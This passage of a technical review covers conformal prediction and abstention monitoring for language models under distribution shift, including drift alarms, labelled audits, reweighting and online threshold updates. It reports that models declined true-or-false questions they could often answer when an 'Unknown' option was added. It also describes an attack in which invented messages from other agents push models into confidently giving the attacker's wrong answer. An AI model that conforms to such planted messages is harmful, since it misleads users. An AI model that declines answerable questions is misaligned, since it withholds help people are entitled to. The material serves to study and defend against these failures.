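Lowering the temperature can remove the correct answer from a set without changing how the model ranks the options. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares the options' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the threshold admits every option with at least 0.14, so the set has three options. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.72, 0.18, 0.07 and 0.03. With the same threshold, the set keeps only the first two options and loses the correct answer if it is the third.

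Sets can also become empty. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose one of 14 topics, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage averaged 22% under the worst pairings of settings, and its sets averaged 0.22 topics. At least 78% of the sets must therefore have been empty. A system that answers only when its set holds exactly one option would abstain on all of these prompts, so abstention would rise as set size fell. On MMLU-Pro, such a system might answer more often because some sets shrink from several options to one.

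The effect can also be harmless. With four-bit weights, a temperature of 0.5 and thresholds from other settings, Qwen2.5-7B's DBpedia sets grew from an average of about 0.91 topics to 0.97, and coverage rose from about 90% to 95%.

### Set sizes as a fingerprint

Doula and Mühlhäuser also use set sizes to work out which of the 12 settings produced an output. They calibrate a separate threshold for each setting. For a new prompt, they apply all 12 thresholds to the output and record the set sizes. A logistic regression, trained on outputs from known settings, then predicts the setting from these sizes.

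In the example above, suppose the threshold admits options with a probability of at least 0.14 at temperature 1 and at least 0.05 at temperature 0.5. The sets then contain three and four options at temperature 1, and two and three at temperature 0.5. A set of three could come from either temperature, but the two set sizes together distinguish them.

The prediction is a conformal set that lists the plausible settings. To be safe, the system uses the loosest threshold among them. On MMLU-Pro, the list contained the true setting 91% to 97% of the time, but it held between five and eight of the 12 settings on average. As a result, the final answer sets averaged 8.6 options instead of 7.1, and their coverage was 95% or higher. On DBpedia, the list averaged about three settings for four of the models, probably because the method could identify the temperature but not the number format. On MobileActions,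 a set of phone commands, the list held 11.8 of the 12 settings for Qwen2.5-7B, so the fingerprint was almost useless.

This method needs examples from every setting and assumes that the prompts have not changed. An easier question concentrates the model's probability, as a lower temperature does, so the same list of sizes could come from an easy question at a temperature of 1 or an ordinary one at 0.5. If users move to new topics, the operator of a service could mistake that change for a different temperature.

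### Wrong answers from other agents

In some systems, several language models discuss a question, and each sees the others' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested whether a threshold calibrated on models answering alone keeps its coverage when they see other answers. They kept each question the same and added six invented messages from other agents, such as "I think this answer is (B)", all naming the same wrong option. Across four open-weight models with a shared threshold, coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

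The set sizes come from averaging the four models' probabilities and treating the result as one system. Under pressure, its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, the share of questions with a one-option set dropped from 44.6% to 9.2%, and sets averaged 2.4 of the four options. If the system answered only when its set had one option and passed everything else to a person, its abstention rate would rise from 55.4% to 90.8%, which a developer would notice at once.

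The answers the system still gave were unsafe. Hu and Su found that when the added messages changed the system's first choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the attacker's answer in 12.1% of cases, so the system would have given that answer without asking a person. In their data, a typical test half had 150 questions, of which 64 changed from right to wrong. About eight of those 64 led to a set with only the attacker's answer, and the system produced only about 14 one-option sets in total. By this rough estimate, more than half of the answers it still gave were probably the attacker's.

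The strong signal may depend on averaging the models. Gemma-2-9B mostly kept its answers, while Qwen2.5-7B usually switched, so the average would often split its probability between two options and produce a larger set. A single model that switches confidently does not produce a larger set. With Qwen2.5-32B alone, 71.4% of the questions that changed from right to wrong ended with a set containing only the wrong answer, and coverage was 63.0%.

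A method that already returns every option cannot produce larger sets. Hu and Su also tried a score that adds up the probabilities of the higher-ranked options, and its sets averaged 4.0 of four options. Coverage on the questions they examined barely fell, but neither set size nor coverage was informative to the user.

### When a model says "Unknown"

The abstention rates so far come from a threshold on a score. A model can also abstain in words, and this kind of abstention is even more sensitive to the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems, each with a definite answer of true or false, and then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

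The models chose the added option almost as often when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Cerulean" or "Triangular". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again. The models answered about 66% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstention came from a bias, not an inability to answer. The figures support this only partly. If the models could reliably answer some of these questions and guessed on the rest, they would need to answer about 32% reliably to reach 66%. Abstention on the other two-thirds seems to reflect uncertainty. The declined questions were also harder than average, since the models' accuracy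 on all the true-or-false questions had been 79%.

The extra option even made the remaining answers more reliable. Without it, the models got about 21% of the questions wrong. With it, they declined to answer 34.5% and got about 6% of all questions wrong, or 9% of those they answered. A monitor would show a large rise in abstention caused by one added word in the template, although the questions had not changed and the answers were no less reliable. A developer should therefore count refusals the model states separately from those the threshold produces.

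### The directions side by side

The next table sorts these results and two from earlier sections: Correia and Louizos's test on corrupted photographs, and the move from SQuAD to Wikipedia text in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. An answer set counts as an error if it lacks the correct answer. For systems that abstain, errors are measured among the questions they answer.

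| What a developer would see | Errors rose | Errors fell |
|---|---|---|
| More abstention or larger sets | Reasoning template (Qwen); wrong answers from other agents; next-token sets on Wikipedia text | Reasoning template (Llama, Gemma); formal template (Gemma); "Unknown" option; changed settings on DBpedia (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| No change | Corrupted photographs | – |
| Less abstention or smaller sets | Formal template (Qwen, Llama); changed settings on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA | – |

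Errors rose in eight of these 13 results, and abstention or set size also rose in only three of those eight. These counts do not estimate how often a real service would receive a correct warning, because researchers tend to publish cases in which a guarantee fails. They do show that more abstention does not always mean more errors. The bottom-right cell is probably empty because of which experiments have been run. When users move to easier questions, a model should decline less and make fewer errors, as Llama probably did when Salem and colleagues moved it from MMLU-Pro to ARC.

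So a change in either direction is a reason to investigate. An alarm triggered only by more abstention or larger sets would have missed five of the eight failures, even with unlimited data.

### Building an alarm

To set a baseline for the alarm, the developer fixes the threshold, model version, template and serving settings, runs the system on prompts like those used for calibration, and records the abstention rate and the number of sets of each size. These prompts need no labels. The developer must measure the baseline again after every recalibration, because a new threshold changes the abstention rate and the set sizes even if the prompts stay the same. For instance, a repair that reweights the calibration cases can enlarge the sets.

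The basic test compares the abstention rate among n new prompts with the baseline rate p₀. If nothing has changed, the new rate has a standard error of

√( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

For Qwen with the standard template, p₀ is 13.1%, so the standard error for 100 prompts is 3.4 percentage points. The reasoning template raised the rate to 32.6%, almost six standard errors above the baseline, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

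The baseline also has sampling error. If it comes from n₀ prompts, and p is the abstention rate in both samples combined, the standard error of the difference is

√( p(1 − p)(1/n₀ + 1/n) )

With a baseline from 586 prompts, the size of Salem and colleagues' test half, the standard error is 4.0 points, and the rise is still almost five times that.

To plan the alarm, the developer needs to know how many prompts it takes to notice a change of a given size. For a test that reacts to changes in both directions and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a 90% chance of detecting a change from p₀ to p₁ requires approximately

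n = ( 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The table below applies this formula to the experiments, treating the baseline as exact. If the baseline comes from an equally small sample, the developer needs roughly twice as many prompts.

| Change | Abstention rate | New prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from other agents, averaged models | 55.4% to 90.8% | 15 |
| Reasoning template, Qwen | 13.1% to 32.6% | 42 |
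| Reasoning template, Llama | 27.1% to 47.5% | 55 |
| Formal template, Llama | 27.1% to 18.8% | about 270 |
| Formal template, Qwen | 13.1% to 10.0% | about 1,100 |
| Reasoning template for only 10% of Qwen's prompts | 13.1% to 15.1% | about 3,300 |
| Formal template, Gemma | 47.9% to 49.6% | about 9,100 |

A change that is easy to detect is not necessarily dangerous. The change in Llama under the reasoning template takes only 55 prompts to detect, although it made the answers safer. The change that used up most of Llama's safety margin takes about five times as many prompts to detect.

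In the second-to-last row, only a tenth of the prompts change. The unaffected prompts dilute the effect, so the overall rate moves only a tenth as much and detecting the change takes almost 80 times as many prompts. Separate baselines for each language or type of user reduce this dilution but make false alarms more likely.

These calculations treat prompts as independent. But if one parent sends five questions about the same earache, the system may decline all of them for the same reason. With m prompts per user and a correlation of r between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For 100 prompts from 20 users with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.0 points.

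### Tests for a continuous stream

Each time a service tests its incoming prompts for change, it risks another false alarm. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would go off about 18 times a year even if the prompts never changed. Saeed and colleagues avoid this by simulating whole streams of unchanged prompts and setting the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the streams ever trigger it. They run three kinds of test.

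The first is CUSUM, a running total that detects small but lasting changes. To monitor Qwen's abstention rate, the developer could use a simple version with a reference value of 0.23, halfway between the baseline rate of 13.1% and the 32.6% rate with the reasoning template. Each declined question then adds 0.77 to the total and each answered question subtracts 0.23, though the total never drops below zero. At the baseline rate, the total falls by about 0.1 per question on average and stays near zero. With the reasoning template, it rises by about 0.1 per question until it reaches the alarm level.

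The second, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the whole distribution of a score in a recent window with the baseline distribution. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so it can detect a change even when the average stays the same.

Doula and Mühlhäuser's results show that an average over temperatures can hide a failure at one of them. DeepSeek-R1-7B's sets on CommonsenseQA held about 2.6 options when the model was calibrated and used at the same settings. With thresholds from other settings, the sets averaged 2.9 options over the four temperatures, and coverage averaged 88%. At a temperature of 0.5, the sets held only 1.7 options and coverage was 76%, while the other three temperatures averaged 3.3 options and 92% coverage. An operator running the model at all four temperatures would see a slightly larger average set and could miss the failure at the lowest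 temperature.

The third test counts how often the model picks each answer. Suppose a system sorts news into four topics that are equally common in the baseline, so the expected count in a window of 50 articles is 12.5 per topic. If the model assigns 30, 10, 6 and 4, the chi-squared statistic is 34.2. This is the sum of the squared differences from the expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A value above 7.8 would occur only about 5% of the time without a change. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, this kind of test detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each answer was. Tests based on confidence or embeddings missed these changes.

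Such a change does not necessarily make the model worse, as the example of ear infections and earwax showed, so the developer still has to check whether it matters.

### False alarms and silent failures

Measuring how unfamiliar a prompt is does not solve this problem either. Saeed and colleagues compute the distance between a new prompt's embedding and those of the most similar calibration prompts, but they deliberately exclude it from the score used to decide whether to answer. On tasks that require choosing one of many customer intents, distant prompts often led to errors. But an alarm based on distance would have wrongly flagged some requests from another unfamiliar dataset, which were easy despite being far away. It would also have missed knowledge questions that resembled the calibration prompts but produced confident wrong answers.

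They instead use the distance to choose between two thresholds, switching to the stricter one if a prompt looks unfamiliar or an alarm has gone off. A false alarm then loses some answers but adds no errors, counted across all prompts. In their tests, choosing thresholds by distance changed the results little.

A developer can reduce false alarms by checking for harmless causes first. The most useful check after a rise in abstention is to rerun the same questions with the old template, model version and settings. If abstention returns to normal, the cause is in the system, not the users' questions. If the system has several agents, the developer can also rerun the questions without the other agents' messages. These checks locate the cause, but they don't show whether the answers are right.

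### The labelled audit

Checking that requires correct answers, so the developer also needs experts to mark a small random sample of new prompts. Suppose they mark 100 answered questions when the error limit is 10%. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, 16 or more wrong answers would occur only about 4% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence of a breach. At Qwen's error rate of 20.3% under the reasoning template, this audit would detect the breach almost nine times in ten. About 20 labelled prompts would give a 90% chance of detecting the fall in coverage from 90.2% to 63.9% that Doula and Mühlhäuser report.

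Small increases in the error rate are much harder to confirm. Detecting the rise in Llama's error rate from 7.7% to 9.9% would take about 1,700 marked answers, while detecting the accompanying fall in abstention would take about 270 unlabelled prompts. It therefore makes sense to mark extra answers when abstention changes, and to use those marks to decide what to do.

Experts should also mark some of the answers that the system withheld, which it can store without showing them to users. Marking only the answered questions would not reveal whether the service declines too much. If most of the withheld answers are right, as they were when Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown", the service is declining too much and may only need a different template or a new threshold.

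Random sampling can still miss a loss of coverage concentrated in a small group of questions. Hu and Su simulated an attacker who first asks the system each question without other agents' messages, then targets the 10% on which it is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%. Detecting the overall fall would take about 630 labelled prompts, while ten from the affected group would usually be enough. The developer could look for that group as the attacker did, by ranking questions by the system's confidence when it doesn't see those messages.

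The audit has to continue even when no alarm has gone off, because some errors, such as those caused by a new treatment guideline, can leave no trace in unlabelled data. A service that marks 25 answers a week would take four weeks to collect the 100 it needs to detect a doubled error rate, and users would keep receiving wrong answers in the meantime.

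## Which repairs restore the guarantee, and at what cost?

When an audit shows that an old threshold no longer fits, the most reliable repair is to label a few hundred new prompts and recalibrate on them. To reduce labelling, some methods use unlabelled new prompts to reweight the old calibration cases, and others adjust the threshold as feedback on the answers arrives. Reweighting can correct for a new mix of prompts but not for a model that has become less reliable on the same kind of prompt. Feedback can correct for both, but only on average over time.

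### Reweighting with unlabelled prompts

Weighting the calibration cases requires density ratios, which are not feasible to estimate from raw text because almost every prompt is unique. Lin and colleagues' method, domain-shift-aware conformal prediction (DS-CP), estimates them from embeddings instead. It needs the old labelled calibration set and a batch of unlabelled new prompts.

1. Turn every old and new prompt into an embedding. The main experiments used a small model that produces 384 numbers per prompt.
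2. Train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. For each calibration prompt, it gives a probability p that the prompt is new.
3. Convert p into a weight, the estimated density ratio: p / (1 − p) × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts).
4. Add one extra weight, λ, equal to the largest calibration weight, and place it at a score of infinity.
5. Sort the calibration cases by nonconformity score and add up their weights from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight, including λ.
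6. Use this threshold for every prompt in the batch.

Suppose six of nine calibration questions use clinical terms and three use everyday language, and the numbers are reversed in a batch of nine new questions. A classifier that uses only the wording gives p = 1/3 for clinical questions and p = 2/3 for everyday ones, so their weights are 0.5 and 2.

| Score of the correct answer | Wording | Weight | Running total |
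|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Clinical | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | Clinical | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | Everyday | 2 | 3.0 |
| 0.40 | Clinical | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.50 | Clinical | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | Everyday | 2 | 6.0 |
| 0.70 | Clinical | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | Everyday | 2 | 8.5 |
| 0.90 | Clinical | 0.5 | 9.0 |

The weights add up to 9, and λ = 2 brings the total to 11. For an 80% target, the running total must reach 8.8, which happens at a score of 0.90. Without weights, the threshold would be the eighth-smallest score, 0.80. Weighting therefore lowers the minimum probability an option needs to enter the set from 0.20 to 0.10.

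In the standard weighted method, which Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019, the extra weight is the new prompt's own density ratio. With hundreds of dimensions, that ratio can be so large that the answer set contains every option. DS-CP avoids this by using λ as the weight instead, but gives up part of the guarantee. If the density ratios are exact, and prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores as before, the standard method reaches its target coverage. Under the same conditions, DS-CP's coverage can fall below the target by at most the probability that a new prompt's ratio exceeds λ. A prompt with such a ratio is more typical of the new batch than any calibration prompt is.

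Lin and colleagues prove a more general bound that also allows for estimated ratios. Like Barber and colleagues' bound, it depends on distances that a developer can't compute without new labels, so the developer can use it to understand when DS-CP should work but not to certify a level of coverage.

### The cost of concentrated weights

In the example, the effective sample size is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 81/13.5 = 6. At a 90% target, the running total of the weights would have to reach 9.9, but the weights of the nine scores add up to only 9, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains every option. Nine unweighted questions would have been just enough to make it finite. In general, a finite threshold at 90% requires the calibration weights to add up to at least nine times the largest one. A result by Lin and colleagues implies that an effective sample size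 below 9 is never enough to meet this requirement and that one of at least 81 always is.

Weighting can enlarge the answer sets even when there is plenty of calibration data. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts use everyday language, but half of the new prompts do. Each of the ten then gets a weight of about 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40. A new prompt in everyday language also gets a weight of about 50, which is almost 5% of the total, so its threshold moves from the 90% quantile of the weighted calibration scores to the 94.5% quantile. The sets for these prompts grow even if the model handles everyday language just as well as clinical terms.

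Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on the 272 pairs of exam subjects described earlier. Median coverage rose for all 16 models and the shortfall in the worst pairs shrank substantially, but the sets became moderately larger. The paper reports these gains only in plots. Three embedding models and three types of classifier gave similar results, but the choice of λ mattered. Smaller values left coverage too low in some pairs, while values two or five times as large enlarged the sets with little extra coverage.

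Coverage rose most in the pairs where the ordinary threshold had given the lowest coverage. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that DS-CP adapts to the shift instead of enlarging sets indiscriminately. But loosening the threshold for every pair would produce a similar pattern, because a pair that already has 98% coverage can gain at most two points. A better test would compare DS-CP with an ordinary threshold that gives equally large sets. The published comparison uses an ordinary threshold with the same target level, which gives smaller sets.

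### Reweighting a claim filter

*CoFact* uses density ratios for claim filtering. It weights labelled calibration responses and keeps re-estimating the weights as new unlabelled prompts arrive. In the earlier swimmer's ear example, nine responses with equal weights gave a common threshold of 0.71 at an 80% target. Suppose the new prompts resemble the two responses with the highest thresholds, 0.71 and 0.88. If these two and the new prompt get a weight of 2 and the others keep a weight of 1, the weights sum to 13, and the running total must reach 80% of that, or 10.4. The common threshold rises to 0.88, and the filter also deletes the true claim about ear drops.

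The accompanying theory bounds the gap between the actual rate of false responses and the allowed rate α. The bound approaches zero as the number of rounds and calibration cases grows, so it guarantees little in a service's first weeks. It also holds only under covariate shift. *CoFact* reports better results than existing methods on medical questions, on WikiData and on WildChat+, a new dataset of prompts written by real users. WildChat+ is the most relevant of the three to a public service because its shifts come from those users' prompts.

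Noh and colleagues corrected their medical filter in a similar way after moving it to harder questions. A small classifier estimated the density ratio from prompt length, response length and summary statistics of the agreement among resampled responses. Factuality in the risk groups moved closer to the target, and the filter kept about as many claims as before. The test favoured this correction because Noh and colleagues had created the shift by sorting responses by the same kind of agreement score that the classifier used.

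### What reweighting cannot repair

All these weights are computed from the prompts and the model's output, not from new correct answers. In case (b) of the earlier example, the prompts look the same but the model's confident answers are wrong more often. Every density ratio is then 1, so the threshold stays at 0.80 and coverage stays at 67.5%.

Cases (a) and (d) show the same limit when the mix of prompts also changes. In both, unsure prompts grow from 25% to 75% of the total, so they get a weight of 3 and clear prompts a weight of 1/3. Ignoring λ and sampling error, the weighted threshold is still 0.80, because coverage on the old labels is 90% for both kinds of prompt. Actual coverage is 90% in case (a) and 75% in case (d), and reweighting changes neither figure. For a health service, reweighting can correct for a larger share of questions about medication, but not for a new guideline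 that makes last year's answers wrong.

### When the mix of subjects is unknown

If the developer knows which domain each calibration question belongs to, there is no need to estimate a separate ratio for every prompt. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to estimate the share of each domain among the new prompts. They then use the lowest threshold q that satisfies

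Σₖ (share of domain k) × (number of scores in domain k at or below q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α

where nₖ is the number of calibration questions from domain k. Suppose there are 99 medical and 99 legal questions, and 95 of the medical scores and 80 of the legal ones are at most 0.80. If 70% of new questions are medical, the sum is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5%, so 0.80 meets a 90% target. If only half are medical, the sum is 87.5% and the threshold must rise.

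One version of the method calculates a threshold for each prompt from the classifier's probabilities. Another averages the probabilities over a batch and uses one threshold for the whole batch. The batch version needs a weaker assumption, because the average probabilities must match the true shares but the classifier can misjudge individual prompts. Small errors in the shares lower coverage only slightly. In the example, a true share of 68% instead of 70% would lower it by 0.3 percentage points. On image classification with 26 domains, both versions came close to the coverage of a method given the true mix.

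The language experiment used a third version, which needs no domain labels and has no proof of coverage. It keeps the calibration cases whose embeddings are most similar to the new prompt and gives the closest ones the most weight. LLaMA-3-8B answered trivia questions and school word problems, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the goal was to flag a chosen share of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 mixes of the two kinds of question. On average, the share of wrong answers flagged was close to the target with or without weights, but weighting made it vary less from mix to mix.

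Without weights, the average was probably close to the target because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A real service has only one mix at a time, so it benefits from the smaller variation. But trivia and word problems are easy to tell apart, while exam questions and patients' questions about the same illness may have very similar embeddings. None of the three versions can correct for a domain missing from the calibration set.

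Thresholds that differ between prompts also make set size harder to interpret. Two questions with identical model probabilities can get sets of different sizes because the classifier assigned them to different domains.

### Refusing to certify a threshold

A system can always keep its error rate low by declining to answer almost every prompt, so an operator may also require a minimum answer rate. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when a developer can guarantee both rates on new prompts, using labelled old prompts and unlabelled new ones. Its procedure either certifies a threshold or refuses to certify one.

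A developer can check the guarantee on the answer rate with unlabelled new prompts alone, by counting how many the system would answer. Checking the guarantee on the error rate requires the old labels, reweighted to the new mix of prompts. Suppose the system answers 100 clinical questions with 4 errors and 100 everyday questions with 14 errors, so 9% of its answers are wrong. If the new mix gives clinical questions a weight of 0.5 and everyday questions a weight of 2, the error rate becomes (0.5 × 4 + 2 × 14) / (0.5 × 100 + 2 × 100) = 12%. A threshold that met a 10% error limit on the old mix would therefore exceed it on the new one.

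To estimate the weights, the developer divides prompts into a fixed number of groups in advance and compares each group's share of the old prompts with its share of the new ones. The procedure certifies a threshold only if the upper confidence bound on the weighted error is below the limit by a margin that allows for errors in the weights, and the lower confidence bound on the answer rate is at least the required minimum. If several thresholds pass, the procedure picks the one with the highest lower bound on the answer rate.

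More data is required as the demanded answer rate approaches the highest rate achievable within the error limit. Halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of both labelled and unlabelled prompts needed. Liu and colleagues also prove that no amount of data is enough in general if the developer knows only an upper limit on the density ratios. The developer must therefore assume something more about the shift, such as a constant ratio within each group.

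Having to estimate the weights made it much harder to certify a threshold. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the true weights certified a threshold in 583, while the version with estimated weights did so in only 8. Neither certified a threshold that violated its guarantees. In one setting, the first version needed 16,384 samples to certify reliably and the second needed 1,048,576, although part of this difference comes from other details of the two procedures. With about a million samples, the second version always succeeded when there were four groups of prompts but never when there were 16 or more. A simple rule that treated its estimates as exact certified a threshold in all 1,024 settings but clearly violated its guarantees in 662.

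Liu and colleagues also used questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) as the old data and questions about news articles (NewsQA) as the new data. They allowed an error rate of 10% and required an answer rate of 60%. The procedure refused to certify a threshold in all 1,000 runs with each model, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels for the news questions later showed that this was correct, because Llama could answer only about 5% of the questions within the 10% limit, and DeepSeek about 21%. The simple rule nevertheless certified a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of runs, with an average error rate of 28%.

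A refusal alone wouldn't have shown that the goal was unachievable, because this procedure refuses in most settings where the goal is achievable. The procedure also doesn't protect against a less reliable model. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues shifted prompts within each group towards harder ones, which broke the assumption of a constant ratio, and the procedure certified thresholds that violated the guarantees.

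### Updating the threshold after every prompt

If the correct answer becomes known soon after each prompt, the developer can let past misses determine the threshold. Opoku and Banahene use a rule that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021. It replaces the fixed error rate α with a level αₜ that changes after every prompt t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the answer set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the level by 0.018 and each success raises it by 0.002. A lower level raises the threshold and enlarges the answer sets. The threshold comes from the scores of earlier correct answers, often only the most recent ones.

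This rule controls the long-run error rate for any sequence of prompts. If αₜ falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite, a miss is impossible and the level rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, a miss is certain and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Over T prompts it moves by γ × (αT − number of misses), so the number of misses can't drift far from αT. Starting from α₁ = α, this gives

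| share of misses − α | ≤ ( max(α, 1 − α) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With the values above, the share of misses is within 4.6 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 prompts and within about half a point after 10,000. These bounds hold even if the model's reliability changes, so the rule also works after a new guideline or a change of template.

The guarantee holds only on average over time. A system that gave nine users in every ten all the options and the tenth an empty set would meet a 90% target indefinitely. Opoku and Banahene also show that over any stretch of K prompts, the share of misses equals α plus the fall in the level divided by Kγ. If the level falls by 0.24 over 120 prompts, one in five of those sets missed the correct answer, even if the long-run average is on target.

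### Do similarity weights still help?

Opoku and Banahene combined the update with similarity weights in a method called PromptShift-CRC. It gives more weight to past prompts whose embeddings resemble the current prompt's, and relies on the most recent prompts if the current one looks unfamiliar. Their proof of long-run control holds for any choice of weights, so average coverage can't show whether the weights help. They therefore also counted violations soon after each change in the prompts.

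The table shows violations in the first 150 prompts after a change, with a target of 10%. The second column of results is from GPT-2's continuations of 4,000 prompts that Opoku and Banahene arranged in blocks by toxicity. In that column, a violation is a continuation whose toxicity score exceeds the threshold.

| Method | Simulated data | GPT-2 continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
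| Recent prompts, no update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Recent prompts with the update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The update accounts for most of the improvement. PromptShift-CRC's small advantage on the GPT-2 data disappeared when the simpler method used a longer window of recent prompts. At equal average thresholds, the two methods never differed by more than 0.55 percentage points in any setting. DtACI, an online method that combines several step sizes and uses no similarity weights, did as well or better in most settings.

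This is partly because the similarity weights were nearly equal. On the GPT-2 data, similarity weighting alone had an effective sample size of 727 out of 768 past prompts. Sharper weights reduced this to 67 but brought no consistent gain. On MMLU, the 90% quantile of the scores hardly differed between broad subject areas, so the weights had little to correct. At a 70% target the quantiles did differ, but the weights still did not help. The language models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so results for larger ones may differ.

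These findings are compatible with the gains from DS-CP. Lin and colleagues compared DS-CP with a fixed threshold and had no labels for the new prompts, whereas PromptShift-CRC receives the outcome after every prompt. With that feedback, the weights add little. The one practical advantage of PromptShift-CRC is that the developer doesn't have to pick a window, and it always beat the worst choice of window.

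### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

Most services never learn the correct answer, but users may rate the answers they receive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses these ratings to adjust an abstention threshold. Its method, ExAUL, keeps a probability for each of 1,000 candidate thresholds. It draws one at random for every question and shifts probability towards thresholds with low losses.

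A right answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of almost 1, and declining carries a penalty slightly above the error limit α. With a 10% limit and 30,000 questions, declining has a lower expected penalty than answering once the chance of a wrong answer exceeds about 10.6%.

One rating provides information about many thresholds. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7 and the system answers because it drew a threshold of 0.5. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have led to the same answer, so the rating applies to all of them. If the system declines, it learns only that every threshold above the model's confidence would also have led it to decline. Lee and colleagues prove that with this shared feedback, the excess over the error limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as long as the answer rate does not approach zero. The result holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen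 by an adversary who reacts to the system's earlier decisions.

The ExAUL experiments used mixtures of TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions (NQ), with a 10% error limit and 60,000 questions. The table shows the error rate among answered questions. In the "mixed" streams, the two kinds of question appear in random order, and in the "switch" streams, all TriviaQA questions come first.

| Share of NQ questions | GPT-5.4, mixed | Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | GPT-5.4, switch | Llama-3.1-8B, switch |
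|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.1% | 12.4% |

The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in most streams where NQ questions were the majority. This doesn't violate the theorem, whose bound is loose even for streams this long. If the system answers half of 60,000 questions, the bound allows an error rate of roughly 20% at 95% confidence. Error rates also differed greatly between the two datasets. In every mixture, about 16% to 21% of the answers to NQ questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. Users who asked the harder questions therefore got an error rate above the limit even when the overall rate was well below it.

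After the switch to medical exam questions, the repair kept the error rate close to the limit by making the system abstain more.

The ratings in these experiments came from a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, which was given the reference answers and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample. A user, such as a parent asking about an earache, has no reference answer to check against. If users noticed only 30% of wrong answers, a system that kept negative ratings at 10% of its answers could be giving wrong answers a third of the time.

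### Reading the signals after a repair

Every repair that changes the threshold needs a new baseline for set size and abstention. Lin and colleagues warn against taking larger sets as a sign that the model itself "has become intrinsically reliable". Larger sets also do not prove that the model has become less certain, because they may only reflect a low effective sample size.

To separate the effect of changed scores from that of a stricter threshold, the developer can keep applying the old threshold without showing users the results. When Salem and colleagues gave Qwen a reasoning template and then recalibrated, abstention rose by 50.9 percentage points. Changes in the model's scores accounted for 19.5 points and the stricter threshold for the other 31.4. A developer who compared only the final rate with the old baseline would greatly overestimate how much the scores had changed.

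A threshold that changes after every prompt provides no stable baseline, so the old threshold is again the better reference for set size. The level αₜ is a more direct warning because it falls over a period only if the miss rate exceeds the target. However, it depends on labels, and unlabelled measures of novelty are a poor substitute. Opoku and Banahene tested whether a prompt's distance from earlier prompts predicts violations. On MMLU, this distance ranked a violation above a non-violation 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the GPT-2 data, the most unfamiliar tenth of the prompts had fewer violations than the rest.
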